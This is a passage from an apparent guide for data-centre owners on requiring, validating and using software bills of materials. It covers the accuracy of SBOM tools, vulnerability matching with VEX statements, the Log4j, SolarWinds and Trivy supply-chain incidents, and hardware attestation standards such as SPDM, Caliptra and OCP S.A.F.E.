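Suppliers can produce an SBOM at three stages, and the results differ. A source SBOM lists the components specified in the program's project files, but the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, may use a slightly different version of a component. A build SBOM records what went into the firmware as the supplier assembled it. A binary SBOM lists the components that an analysis tool recognises in the finished file.

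NTIA advises buyers to ask for the build SBOM. Drukarev, whose company FOSSA sells SBOM software, also considers it generally the most accurate type. A binary SBOM is the fallback for old equipment whose source code is no longer available, including some of the plant in any data centre that has taken over an existing building.

A build SBOM may include components that its author did not build. Halden built the CC-40's firmware but received PanelServe already compiled, so it has to rely on Brightgate for information about what PanelServe contains. This is a reason to prefer linked SBOMs. Each has its own generation context, so the buyer can see which parts the author built.

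### Gaps, corrections and access

CISA asks SBOM authors to distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding. Earlier guidance, as described by Inside Government Contracts, accepted redaction only where a contract forbids disclosure, which is a good rule to copy. Suppliers should also have a process for answering questions about security-related redactions, and CISA says buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. It is also worth adding NTIA's default to the contract, so that the buyer assumes a component's dependency list is incomplete unless the author states that it is complete.

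The supplier should issue a new SBOM with every new build or release, and a revised one when it finds an error. Owners of plant equipment need the SBOM for the installed version as well as the latest one, because a controller may run the same firmware for years. They should receive the SBOM for each update before the maintenance window so that staff can see what the update changes.

In 2021 NTIA asked buyers to accept good-faith errors in SBOMs without penalty. CISA now expects prompt corrections and accepts that buyers may count errors against a supplier. Overly harsh penalties would discourage suppliers from admitting mistakes, so a contract could excuse errors that a supplier reports itself.

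Overly strict confidentiality terms can stop the people who need an SBOM from using it. CISA accepts access controls as long as they don't prevent authorised parties from sharing the data or loading it into trusted security tools. The contract should name those parties, including the site's operator, any outside monitoring company and the investigators who would respond to an attack. It should also let the owner keep copies. NTIA notes that embedded devices can point to an SBOM stored online, but the link may stop working while equipment such as a chiller is still in use.

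### Software in the supplier's cloud

Some data-centre software runs off site. A chiller maker, for example, may run its monitoring service on its own cloud servers and change the code several times a day. NTIA's interim approach was for cloud providers to declare that they keep an internal SBOM and can act on it quickly. CISA now applies the same minimum to cloud services as to other software, but acknowledges that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both providers and customers. It suggests automated snapshots and leaves their frequency to later work.

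Buyers should ask for a full SBOM for anything installed in the building, including the gateway that connects the equipment to the supplier's cloud. For the cloud service, they can ask for a snapshot on request and prompt answers about whether the service contains a given component now and whether it did on a given date. NTIA raised the question about past dates as a possible use for government agencies. After a breach, an owner would need the answer about past dates to find out whether the service was vulnerable while it was connected to the plant.

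### Equipment that contains AI models

An ordinary SBOM lists the code around an AI model but not the data used to train it. This omission mainly concerns companies that train and run models. It affects infrastructure buyers when a supplier builds a model into the product, for instance to adjust cooling.

CISA treats AI as software, so the 17 fields apply to it. CISA adds no fields specific to AI, but mentions that the descriptions developers publish with models and datasets may be useful. For more detail, it refers to *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission.

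The G7 document has 50 elements in seven groups, covering the SBOM itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. For each model, the working group asks for the producer, version, training methods and a hash of the weights. For each dataset, it asks where the data came from and whether it is sensitive. The infrastructure elements cover the firmware and libraries needed to run the system and include a link to an HBOM, which could connect a model to the accelerator servers it runs on. The working group considered adding the system's degree of autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may regulate autonomy differently.

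Friedman and Leiserson (2026), writing for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that the G7's list is not really a minimum, since they count 48 elements. They object that the G7 describes the elements as "not mandatory", and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently. They also criticise the working group for not consulting widely, as NTIA had. Allan Friedman led the US government's SBOM work for years, so he is partly defending his own method. Even so, the objection to open-ended elements is sound, because two suppliers could give honest answers that no software could compare.

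Friedman and Leiserson's own starting set is smaller. For each model or dataset, it covers the name, version, licence and immediate supplier, plus a cryptographic check that nobody has altered it. For models, it also includes the original developer and any earlier model the developer derived it from. They would leave a dataset's country of origin and processing history until people agree how to record them.

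Several problems remain with any version. Datasets may be too large or change too often to hash easily. Many of the biggest model developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the most widely used suppliers will provide the least information. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the training-data field and require suppliers to record what is missing. An SBOM also lists what a system contains but doesn't describe how it behaves when it fetches outside data or uses other programs. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says it expects the G7 guidance to change.

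Until it settles, buyers of cooling equipment that contains a model can ask for the ordinary SBOM plus the model's name, version, producer and predecessor, and a hash of its weights. They should also ask whether the supplier can replace the model remotely, because a new model could change how the plant runs even if the firmware stays the same.

### Suppliers' objections

The first complaint is usually cost. Tools can fill in most of the new fields about the SBOM itself, such as its format and the tool's version. The expensive part is probably getting accurate information from other suppliers, which will burden small makers of pumps and sensors most. Vague or conflicting demands add to the cost. Friedman and Leiserson warn that uncertainty over what an AI SBOM must contain could lead companies to collect data of little value.

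Buyers can keep the cost down by accepting both formats and citing the common list instead of writing their own. Much of the work may be unavoidable anyway, because a manufacturer that sells internationally probably has to compile an SBOM for somebody. Agencies in Europe, Asia and the Pacific have endorsed component transparency in CISA's *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025), and Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker with 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations.

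An SBOM exposes fewer trade secrets than suppliers sometimes suggest, because it lists component names and versions but no source code. A competitor who obtained it could still learn which licensed software a product depends on, so a supplier can reasonably ask for a contract that keeps the SBOM confidential, but has no good reason to withhold it from the buyer.

If a supplier refuses to hand over the list, the contract can instead require it to know what is in its products and to answer questions about them. Friedman and Leiserson propose this compromise for AI, but it would also work for firmware. They acknowledge that customers would have to take the supplier's word that the data exists. Customers would also lose the main advantage of an SBOM, an immediate answer on the day a flaw appears.

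Some suppliers may fear that a full list will make their product look insecure. NTIA points out that more disclosed flaws can be a good sign, because they show that researchers are examining the software and the supplier is dealing with what they find. Buyers who score bids by counting known flaws would reward the suppliers that list the least.

Withholding an SBOM hinders customers, who have hundreds of products to check, more than attackers, who need only one. Anyone with a copy of the firmware, which is often a free download, can analyse it with the same binary tools that buyers use. An SBOM does save an attacker the work of extracting exact versions, but this is a stronger argument against publishing SBOMs or storing them carelessly. Owners should therefore restrict access to them as tightly as to the inventory.

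## Check the software bill of materials and use it when a flaw is found

In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to log events. If a vulnerable version logged text containing a specially written address, it could download code from that address and run it. An attacker only had to get the text logged, for instance by typing it into the user-name box of a login page. The flaw, CVE-2021-44228, received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

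Most organisations could not tell which of their products contained Log4j, because it usually arrived inside other companies' software, such as VMware's vCenter, which many data centres use to manage virtual servers. Developers often packed the library into a larger file, where a search by file name would miss it. Organisations had to question suppliers and scan servers, then repeat the work as the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, issued four updates before the end of the month.

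With accurate SBOMs, an owner could have replaced much of this work with one search for log4j-core, the part of the library that contained the flaw. A search for "log4j" would also have flagged safe products that contained only a companion part, log4j-api, and products that contained the older Log4j 1, which had other flaws but not this one.

Many more organisations now use SBOMs, but the problem remains. In December 2025, a flaw in React, a toolkit for building web pages, exposed many sites to attack. Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias (2026) write in *Software Dark Matter* that the response showed there was still no established automated way to confirm or rule out the presence of an open-source component. Owners should therefore check each SBOM when it arrives, while there is time to have it corrected.

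### Validate the file

The first checks take little effort, and software can do them all. It should confirm that the SBOM follows the SPDX or CycloneDX version it names, that the author's signature is valid, that every required field has a value or an explicit "unknown", and that the firmware matches the hash in the SBOM.

An SBOM can pass the format and signature checks and still be empty. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three popular SBOM generators on projects from which they had removed the lockfile, the file that records the exact version of every component. Two of the tools, Syft and Trivy, produced SBOMs with no components. An owner should reject an empty SBOM and question one much shorter than those of similar products.

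Blank producer names are another warning sign. None of the three tools filled in the producer's name for any component. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, found the same gap in SBOMs that GitHub, the code-hosting site, generated for 10,000 projects, and none of those SBOMs met NTIA's 2021 minimum. If the producer is missing throughout, the manufacturer has probably run a free tool and forwarded the output without reading it.

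### Compare it with the firmware

CISA leaves completeness and accuracy outside its minimum elements, but suggests using binary analysis to look for components that the SBOM omits.

To check the SBOM, staff unpack the firmware with a tool such as Binwalk, which finds the file systems and programs inside. A scanner then lists the components it recognises, and staff compare this list with the SBOM. If the scanner finds a component that the SBOM lacks, the supplier should explain it, since either the SBOM is incomplete or the scanner has made a mistake. A component that appears only in the SBOM is less worrying, because scanners miss a lot in firmware.

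*Automated SBOM-Driven Vulnerability Triage for IoT Firmware* (2026) explains why the software in IoT firmware is hard to identify. To save space, developers strip out the labels that would help to identify a version. They also compile libraries into the main program, which leaves no separate file to inspect, and use compressed file systems that need special tools to open. This kind of firmware usually lacks the package manager that records installed software on an ordinary server. If the maker has encrypted the firmware, the owner has to ask for an unencrypted copy or an independent laboratory's report.

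The choice of SBOM tool can decide whether the check finds anything. In *UniBOM*, Safronov, Bostan and colleagues (2025) unpacked 258 firmware images for wireless routers: 104 from OpenWrt, 100 from TRENDnet and 54 from D-Link. They generated SBOMs with several tools and matched them all to known flaws with one program. The SBOMs from Syft led to 4,582 matches, but those from Trivy and Microsoft's SBOM tool led to none. An owner who had used either of those two tools might have concluded that none of the images had known flaws.

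The researchers had no verified list of what the routers contained, so nobody knows how many of the 4,582 matches were correct or how many flaws Syft missed. They were also promoting their own tool, UniBOM, which produced the same total as Syft because it uses Syft for this step. The result probably applies to many BMCs, which often run a small version of Linux, as these routers do. It applies less well to pump and valve controllers, which may have no conventional operating system or file system for a scanner to read.

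Much of this work still needs a specialist. *Toward Cybersecurity Testing and Monitoring of IoT Ecosystems* (2025) describes producing an SBOM from finished firmware as mainly manual. But an owner needs to do it only once for each firmware version, however many servers run it, and can start with the devices ranked highest in the inventory.

### How accurate the tools are

Most accuracy studies test open-source projects, where researchers can establish what the right answer is. Bhuiyan and colleagues did this for 600 of their projects, 200 in each of three programming languages. They used the languages' own tools to work out which components each project needed, then measured the share that each SBOM generator found:

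| SBOM generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |

No generator was best in every test. Many of the components they listed were also wrong. In Python projects, only 13.2% of the components in Syft's SBOMs matched the researchers' list, and GitHub gave the correct version for only 21.6% of the components it had correctly identified. Syft did well on the router firmware, so a generator that does well on one kind of software may do poorly on another.

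Some apparent errors are disagreements about which components a software bill of materials should include. Prado and colleagues checked the tools Syft and Trivy against freshly generated lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. Syft found 43.78% of the JavaScript components and Trivy found 32.71%. For Rust, Syft found 100% and Trivy 83.85%. The JavaScript figures are low mainly because both tools leave out components used only during development, such as test programs. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components that the finished program needed and none of the 4,930 used only to develop it.

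Leaving out development components is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know what is running in a chiller, but less so for one who worries about attacks on the maker's development process. The more serious problem is that Syft included development components for some package managers and excluded them for others. The third tool, cdxgen, found about 99% in both languages but skipped any folder named "examples" and sometimes listed components that did not exist. A contract should state whether the SBOM must include development components, since neither SBOM format specifies this.

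Other SBOM tools also disagree. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared 55,444 SBOMs that six tools produced from 3,287 projects. On average, the tools agreed on less than 13% of the packages. After a year, new versions of the tools also gave results that conflicted with those of the old versions. An owner who upgrades a scanner may therefore see components appear or vanish although the firmware has not changed, so it is useful to record the tool's version.

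Finished software often contains files that no package record covers. Reddypalle and colleagues examined Debian- and Ubuntu-based images from the 5,000 most downloaded on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software packages called containers. On average, 30% of an image's files were missing from its package records (the median was 21%), and every image had some missing. Many of these files were probably harmless, since only about 1% of all files were both unrecorded and likely to affect how the software ran. But that 1% can include programs copied in by hand, which a scanner that reads only package records will miss.

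A supplier that makes its SBOM during the build can avoid some of these errors, but it still has to check the SBOM against what it ships. The same researchers found 57 add-ons for Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, that contained a different version of a component from the one declared. An SBOM based on the declaration could list a safe version while the add-on contained a vulnerable one.

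Running a second software bill of materials generator helps only if it finds components in a different way. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) tested five generators in six programming languages. They often recognised components installed by a package manager but missed many of those added during the build or while the program was running. Most of the generators read the same kinds of package record, so they can all miss the same component.

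### Match components to known flaws

Once the SBOM is good enough, matching software looks up each component's identifier in a vulnerability database. It should repeat the search whenever the database changes, because researchers keep finding flaws in old code.

The results of a search for flaws depend heavily on how the component is identified. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up setuptools, a common Python component, using a package URL with the exact version, 77.0.3, and got two flaws. Without the version they got six, because the database returned flaws for every version. Tools can also report different names for the same component. Prado and colleagues found a project that used a modified copy of react-dom under the original's name. Two tools reported the original name and a third reported the copy's real name, so a search for either name would have missed some of the SBOMs.

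The identifiers in Halden Cooling's SBOM for its chiller controller begin with `pkg:generic`, which specifies no package manager, so a database organised by package manager might return nothing for them. CISA asks SBOM authors to include every identifier a component has, so Halden should add a CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) for SlimTLS, the form used by the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

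Suppose an AI data centre has 10,000 servers and 400 of them hold a flawed component. The owner's check finds 90% of the 400 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,600. It therefore raises 360 true alarms and 192 false ones, and misses 40 flawed servers. More than a third of the 552 alarms are false.

A larger share of the alarms is false when the flaw is rarer. If only 40 servers held the component, the same check would raise 36 true alarms and about 199 false ones. A weaker tool would also increase the false share. If a check found only 26.5% of the 400 servers, the share of components Trivy found in the JavaScript test, it would identify 106 and miss 294.

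Better identifiers reduce both missed servers and false alarms. If exact names and versions raised the detection rate to 95% and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the owner would have 380 true alarms, 48 false alarms and 20 missed servers.

Errors come in groups because servers with the same firmware usually have the same SBOM, so the 40 missed servers might all be one model. Staff who directly inspect the firmware of one server of each model could find all 40 at once, and could dismiss a group of false alarms in the same way.

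### Apply the supplier's VEX statements

A product can contain a flawed component without being vulnerable. The maker may have left out the faulty function, or the product may never use it. Suppliers use VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statements to report, in machine-readable form, whether a given flaw affects a given product. The four possible statuses are affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation.

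Suppose 240 of the 400 servers in the example are a model whose maker removed the faulty function. The maker issues a VEX statement that the model is not affected, so the owner can drop the alarms that the check raised for 216 of these servers. Only the other 160 servers are at risk, and the check found 144 of them and missed 16.

| | At-risk servers found | False alarms | Alarms to work through | At-risk servers missed |
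|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 360 | 192 | 552 | 40 |
| With better identifiers | 380 | 48 | 428 | 20 |
| With the VEX statement | 144 | 192 | 336 | 16 |
| With both | 152 | 48 | 200 | 8 |

The VEX statement reduces the number of servers missed only because 24 of the 40 are harmless, and it does not identify any new servers. If a model is wrongly flagged, its supplier could also clear the false alarms by stating that the component is absent.

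A wrong VEX statement is dangerous, however. If the maker had not removed the function, the owner would have dismissed 216 correct alarms and left 256 vulnerable servers unpatched. Owners should accept a "not affected" statement only if it comes from the supplier, is signed and dated, and gives the exact firmware version and a reason that an engineer can test, such as "the faulty function is not in this build" rather than "we have assessed the risk as low".

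Some scanners produce VEX files automatically, and these files deserve less trust. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (2025), by researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, ran seven such tools on the same container images and found that their results were largely inconsistent. The biggest cause it identified was that the tools consulted different vulnerability databases. An automatic file is useful for deciding what to ask the supplier, but it does not replace an answer from an engineer.

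### Rank what remains, then patch or isolate

Severity scores alone give too many flaws top priority. More than 60% of the matches that Safronov and colleagues found in router firmware were rated high or critical. A score mostly reflects the flaw itself and depends little on where the owner has put the device.

A better order starts with flaws that attackers are already using, which CISA lists in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Devices that an attacker could reach from the internet, a supplier's connection or the office network come next. Within each group, the owner can follow the inventory's ranking of devices by what an attacker could do with control of them, and use the severity score only to break ties. A BMC on a network that suppliers can reach would then come before an isolated camera with a higher score.

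If a patch exists, staff should install it on one machine first and check that the supplier's new SBOM lists the corrected component. They should then update every device of an affected model, including those with no alarm, because the check for the flaw can miss some. After the rollout, they should query each device for its firmware version, because an update can fail unnoticed.

Often no patch is available when a flaw is found. Some server makers took about six weeks to deliver the fix for the MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085. Until a patch arrives, the owner can block access to the vulnerable service, switch off the faulty feature or move the device to a restricted network. During the Log4j emergency, owners could stop the usual form of the attack by blocking servers' outgoing internet connections, since the attack had to fetch its code from outside.

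Isolation has drawbacks, such as losing the supplier's remote monitoring of a chiller. It also tends to stay in place after it is no longer needed, or to be undone when somebody needs the connection back. Each isolated device should have a named person responsible for it and a review date. If the maker has stopped issuing updates, the owner should plan to replace the device.

### What an SBOM cannot show

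Matching finds only disclosed flaws, so before March 2025 even a perfect SBOM would have given no warning of the MegaRAC flaw.

Software with an accurate SBOM can still be malicious. In 2020 attackers got into the system that SolarWinds, an American software company, used to build Orion, its network-monitoring product. They inserted a hidden entry point into one of Orion's own components during the build. SolarWinds then signed the updates and distributed them as usual, and as many as 18,000 customers installed a compromised version. The attackers then broke into a much smaller number of them, including several US government agencies.

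An SBOM would have listed the altered component under its correct name, producer and version. A hash computed after the build would have matched the malicious file. SolarWinds could have found the difference by building the program a second time on a separate, clean system and comparing the two files, but this works only if the build gives identical results each time. Customers could have limited the damage by restricting the outside addresses that Orion could contact.

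A complete and accurate SBOM also does not reveal weak settings or exposed passwords. Reddypalle and colleagues found that every copy of a widely used Jenkins image contained the same secret keys, which were supposed to be unique to each installation. An attacker with one copy could impersonate the machines running the others. In an image for another tool, acme.sh, they found an access token that would have let an attacker alter the project's source code. The developers had deleted the file containing the token, but anyone could still recover it from an earlier layer of the image.

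Stolen passwords are even further outside what an SBOM covers, because an intruder who logs in to a building management system as a technician does not need a software flaw.

### The attack on Trivy

Attackers can also get in through the checking tools. In March 2026 they compromised Trivy, the free scanner that several of these studies tested. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maker Aqua Security, reports that in late February the attackers exploited a wrong setting in the project's automated build system and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some that still worked.

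On 19 March the attackers used them to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also altered trivy-action, which runs the scanner inside other organisations' automated builds. Users select a release by its version label, and the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels to malicious code. Organisations that had changed nothing began running that code at their next build. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, rates the compromise critical, at 9.4.

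The malicious code in trivy-action searched for cloud passwords, remote-login keys and the private keys of websites, and sent them to the attackers. It then let the real scan run, so users saw the results they expected. The team says it contained the attack within about three hours, although some malicious files stayed available until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions. Aqua Security says it has no indication that its commercial products were affected, partly because it adds new Trivy code to them only after a delay and a security review. It does not say how many organisations lost credentials.

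Data-centre owners should run scanners on a separate machine that holds no passwords and has no route to the management or plant networks. The machine needs little beyond the firmware, the SBOM and a copy of the vulnerability database. Owners should select each tool by the hash of its code, because an attacker can point a version label at different code. Waiting a week or two before adopting a new release would also have avoided version 0.69.4, though a scanner's vulnerability data needs to stay current.

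Suppliers run these scanners too, often on the same systems that build their firmware. If an SBOM lists Trivy 0.69.4 as the tool that generated it, the owner should ask the supplier which credentials were on that machine and whether they included the key that signs its firmware. Other suppliers may have used the altered trivy-action with an older version of the scanner, which the SBOM would not show. It is therefore worth asking the same questions of any supplier whose SBOMs list Trivy and date from that month.

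## Require proven identity and verified firmware in servers and network equipment

An SBOM describes the firmware a supplier meant to ship. To learn what a particular server is running and whether it is the one the supplier made, an owner needs evidence from the hardware. The server has to produce that evidence every time it starts, because an intruder who gains access to a BMC or a network card can replace its firmware long after delivery.

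### From the silicon to the verifier

The evidence begins with the root of trust, usually a small circuit with a little read-only code. The factory fixes that code in the silicon, so no update can change it. It also records a digest of the maker's public key in the chip by blowing microscopic fuses, which nobody can restore.

The maker signs each firmware release with the matching private key. When the device starts, the root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the next, and so on until the operating system loads, a process called secure boot. If a check fails, the device stops or falls back to a spare copy.

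In measured boot, the device also records a digest of each piece before running it. It keeps the record in a register that software can add to but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the next piece)

H is the hash function that computes the digests, and ‖ means joining the two values. Malicious firmware cannot erase its own digest, because it would have to find an input that returns the register to the expected value, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

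Buyers need secure boot to block unsigned firmware and measured boot to record which signed version ran, because neither mechanism does both. The Open Compute Project, an industry group through which cloud companies and manufacturers share hardware designs, makes the same distinction in its secure boot specification. The specification avoids the terms "verified boot" and "trusted boot" because engineers use them in different ways, and contracts should too.

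A digest is useful to the operator only if it comes from the right device. The maker gives each device a certificate and its own private key, which the device uses to sign its digests. In the last step, called attestation, a program on a separate machine, the verifier, checks the signed digests against the known-good values it holds.

### One exchange in SPDM

Devices from different makers need a common way to exchange this evidence. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) provides one. It comes from DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers. In a typical exchange, a server's BMC checks an accelerator over the wiring inside the server:

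| Step | What the devices send | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The BMC and the accelerator exchange the versions, features and algorithms they support, and settle on a set | An attacker on the wiring cannot secretly force a weaker algorithm, because the accelerator's later signature also covers these messages |
| Certificate | The accelerator sends its certificate, and the BMC traces it back to the maker's root certificate | A device cannot invent an identity that the maker never issued |
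| Challenge | The BMC sends a fresh random number, and the accelerator signs it together with the earlier messages | An impostor cannot pass with a copied certificate or a recorded reply |
| Measurements | The BMC sends another random number, and the accelerator returns its digests with a signature over both | Nobody can alter the digests on the way or replay an old report from before the firmware changed |
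| Session key | Each side sends a temporary public value, the accelerator signs the exchange, and both compute the same secret key | An attacker cannot wait for the real accelerator to pass and then take over the connection |

The random numbers are 32 bytes long, which gives 2^256 possibilities, so an attacker has no realistic hope of having recorded the right reply.

In the last step the BMC picks a secret number *a* and sends g^a, where g is a public value. The accelerator picks a secret number *b* and sends g^b. Each side can then compute g^(ab), but an eavesdropper who sees only g^a and g^b cannot feasibly do so. Both sides delete *a* and *b* afterwards, so a thief who later steals the accelerator's long-term key cannot decrypt recorded traffic. Real devices use elliptic curves, which work on the same principle with shorter keys, and newer versions of the standard add methods that should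 withstand quantum computers.

Most of these steps are optional in the standard. A device may support certificates but not measurements, or return unsigned measurements, which any intermediary could alter. A buyer who asks only for "SPDM support" could therefore get few of these protections. The requirement should specify signed measurements and encrypted sessions. It should also specify whether the accelerator must check the BMC's identity, since the exchange in the table authenticates only the accelerator.

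### Checking a whole accelerator server

A server with a BMC, UEFI firmware, eight accelerators and ten network cards has 20 sets of firmware to check, not counting drives and power supplies. A root of trust should check the BMC's firmware before the BMC runs and the UEFI firmware before the main processors start. The BMC can then run the SPDM exchange with the accelerators and cards, and pass the results to the verifier in the management zone.

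This means an attacker who controls the BMC could report that everything passed, but still could not forge an accelerator's signature. The verifier should therefore choose the random number itself and receive each signed reply in full, with the BMC only carrying the messages. The verifier should also compare the serial number in each certificate with the inventory, in case a genuine device in another server supplied the reply.

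The BMC needs to attest its own firmware as well. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements of the main processor's start-up. Its report usually doesn't cover the BMC, though buyers may assume it covers the whole machine. SecurityWeek, reporting on guidance from CISA and the National Security Agency, notes that an intruder with access to a BMC could disable the TPM or UEFI secure boot, or spread implants that TPM attestation misses.

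Network cards need as much attention as accelerators because some have their own processors and operating systems and handle the server's traffic before its security software does. Switches also need a root of trust, signed firmware and attestation. Under the 802.1X standard, they can keep a port closed until the connected device has proved its identity. HPE's server security guide covers 802.1X for iLO, the company's BMC.

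Owners who rent out whole servers should repeat the checks between customers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attacks on UEFI firmware become feasible when a customer has full access to the machine. If a check fails, staff should keep the server out of service and preserve its firmware for investigation, since reinstalling the approved version would destroy the evidence.

### Caliptra and other roots of trust

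Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, accelerators and other data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, according to IOActive (2026), a security company that assesses it. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presents Caliptra as a way to make the lowest layer of hardware security more open to inspection. The project publishes its circuit design and firmware.

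Caliptra ties a device's keys to its firmware using a method called DICE. Each chip starts with its own secret and derives the next one from it:

next secret = KDF(current secret, H(next piece of firmware))

A key derivation function (KDF) produces a new key from existing values. If an attacker changes the firmware, the chip derives a different key, so the altered firmware cannot sign as the approved version.

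Openness lets outsiders find mistakes. NCC Group, another security company, found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, and the project addressed them before NCC published its report. One question was whether a chip in debug mode, where engineers can look inside it, could still present a certificate that traces back to the maker. It shouldn't, because anyone who put a chip in debug mode could then impersonate a production device.

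A flaw that reviewers missed in a shared design could also reach chips from several makers at once, as flaws in MegaRAC did with BMCs, and nobody can fully replace code fixed in silicon. I would still favour an inspected common design over a secret one for most buyers, but it is a poor reason to skip the other checks.

Tetrel, which also reviews devices, says that makers may use the Caliptra trademark only for implementations that pass an audit, so a buyer can ask for the audit instead of accepting "Caliptra-based" in a brochure. The founders' support for Caliptra doesn't show which of their products contain it, so buyers have to ask about each chip.

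HPE builds a silicon root of trust into iLO. The non-profit lowRISC manages OpenTitan, an open design for a separate security chip that Google and its partners launched in 2019. A TPM stores measurements and signs reports but doesn't itself stop bad firmware from running, so it can complement these designs but not replace them.

### Equipment that can already attest

Support is widespread but uneven, and the reports cover different things:

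| Equipment | What the owner can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell accelerators | The accelerator's identity, firmware and driver | The rest of the server |
| AMD processors with SEV-SNP and Intel processors with TDX | The processor's security firmware and the initial contents of a protected virtual machine | The BMC and most cards |
| Servers with a TPM | UEFI firmware, start-up settings and the program that loads the operating system | Usually the BMC |
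| HPE Gen11 servers | The identity of components that support SPDM | Components that don't support it |
| Dell servers with Secured Component Verification | Whether the parts match the factory's signed record | Changes to the parts' firmware |

The last of these tools detects parts swapped in transit. A NIST practice guide demonstrates it alongside HPE's equivalent and Seagate drives that can attest their firmware.

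Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode, which secures a group of accelerators for one customer, requires particular firmware and server platforms (Cybersecurity News, 2026), so having the right accelerator model is not always enough. Before placing a large order, a buyer should ask for a sample report from the exact configuration, with its certificates and known-good values, and check it on its own verifier.

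### Independent firmware reviews: OCP S.A.F.E.

Attestation can show that a device runs the maker's firmware, but not that the firmware is secure. Large customers want experts to review the source code, but makers don't want to give it to every customer. The Open Compute Project (OCP) launched S.A.F.E. in 2023 so that many customers could rely on one review.

Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), a maker chooses an approved reviewer and agrees on what the review will cover. The reviewer examines the design and source code, the maker fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes. The maker receives a detailed report, which usually stays confidential. A signed, machine-readable short report identifies the device and the hash of its firmware, and lists the vulnerabilities with severity scores. The maker can claim S.A.F.E. endorsement only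 if this short report appears in OCP's public repository.

An owner can use the hash to match the review to a particular firmware release. The maker may also have to explain how that hash relates to the digests in the attestation report, which can cover separate parts of the same file.

Reviews have three scopes, each building on the one before. Scope 1 covers the design and source code, including hard-coded passwords and outdated libraries. Scope 2 covers the boundaries between parts of the device, and scope 3 covers physical attacks, such as disturbing the power supply to make a chip skip a check. A buyer should specify the scope it requires for each part. For example, OCP describes a processor whose root of trust has a scope 3 review but whose main cores have only a scope 2 review.

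*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes findings from reviews with wider scopes. In one device, unclear boundaries between the main system and a new protected area made it possible for one to exploit the other. In another, NCC's testers tried to bypass secure boot by injecting faults into the main chip, and soon showed that such an attack was plausible.

S.A.F.E. reviews have no pass or fail result, so a report does not certify that a product is secure. The maker chooses the reviewer, decides whether to publish the report, and can withhold findings while it fixes them, typically for up to 90 days. To limit the conflict of interest, OCP bars reviewers that the maker controls, puts new reviewers on a year's probation, and withdraws approval for serious lapses, such as endorsing firmware with hard-coded credentials. Buyers should check that a report exists and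 read its findings.

There is little public evidence of how widely these reviews are used. Atredis Partners was one of the first three reviewers, and IOActive, NCC Group, Tetrel and Keysight now offer reviews too, but the number of reviewers doesn't show how many devices have been reviewed. Kondziela and colleagues refer to "widespread adoption" without giving figures. A buyer can search for shortlisted equipment in OCP's repository, which sorts reports by maker, year and product.

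### Device requirements: OCP S.O.L.I.D.

Under S.A.F.E., each customer decided which security features a device should have. In January 2026 OCP published S.O.L.I.D. v1.0, a list of requirements for servers, accelerators, network equipment and drives. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes Keysight's reviews, all devices share a common baseline and each type has extra requirements, such as those on memory and the root of trust for accelerators.

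Several requirements match links in the chain described above:

- Makers must sign production firmware with an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, and devices must check the signature before installing or running it.
- Devices must refuse to go back to older, vulnerable firmware.
- A root of trust must measure the firmware and make the results available through SPDM 1.5 or later.
- Servers need a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra, with protection against physical attacks.

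Other requirements cover encrypted memory and drives. Remote management pages must have encrypted connections and proper access controls, preferably without passwords.

These requirements are ambitious for equipment already on sale, since makers cannot easily add a root of trust or a new signature check to finished silicon. S.O.L.I.D. allows a device to miss a requirement, in which case the S.A.F.E. reviewer records whether the device is still secure and why. That is reasonable for a new standard, but a buyer who writes only "must comply with S.O.L.I.D." may receive a device with a long list of justified exceptions. The contract should specify which requirements allow no exceptions. Rollback protection and signed measurements are good candidates.

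Tetrel describes makers' S.O.L.I.D. statements as self-declarations, which its staff check during S.A.F.E. reviews, so buyers should ask for both the statement and the review. Nine months after publication, it is too early to judge how many makers will comply.

### NIST's controls for supercomputers

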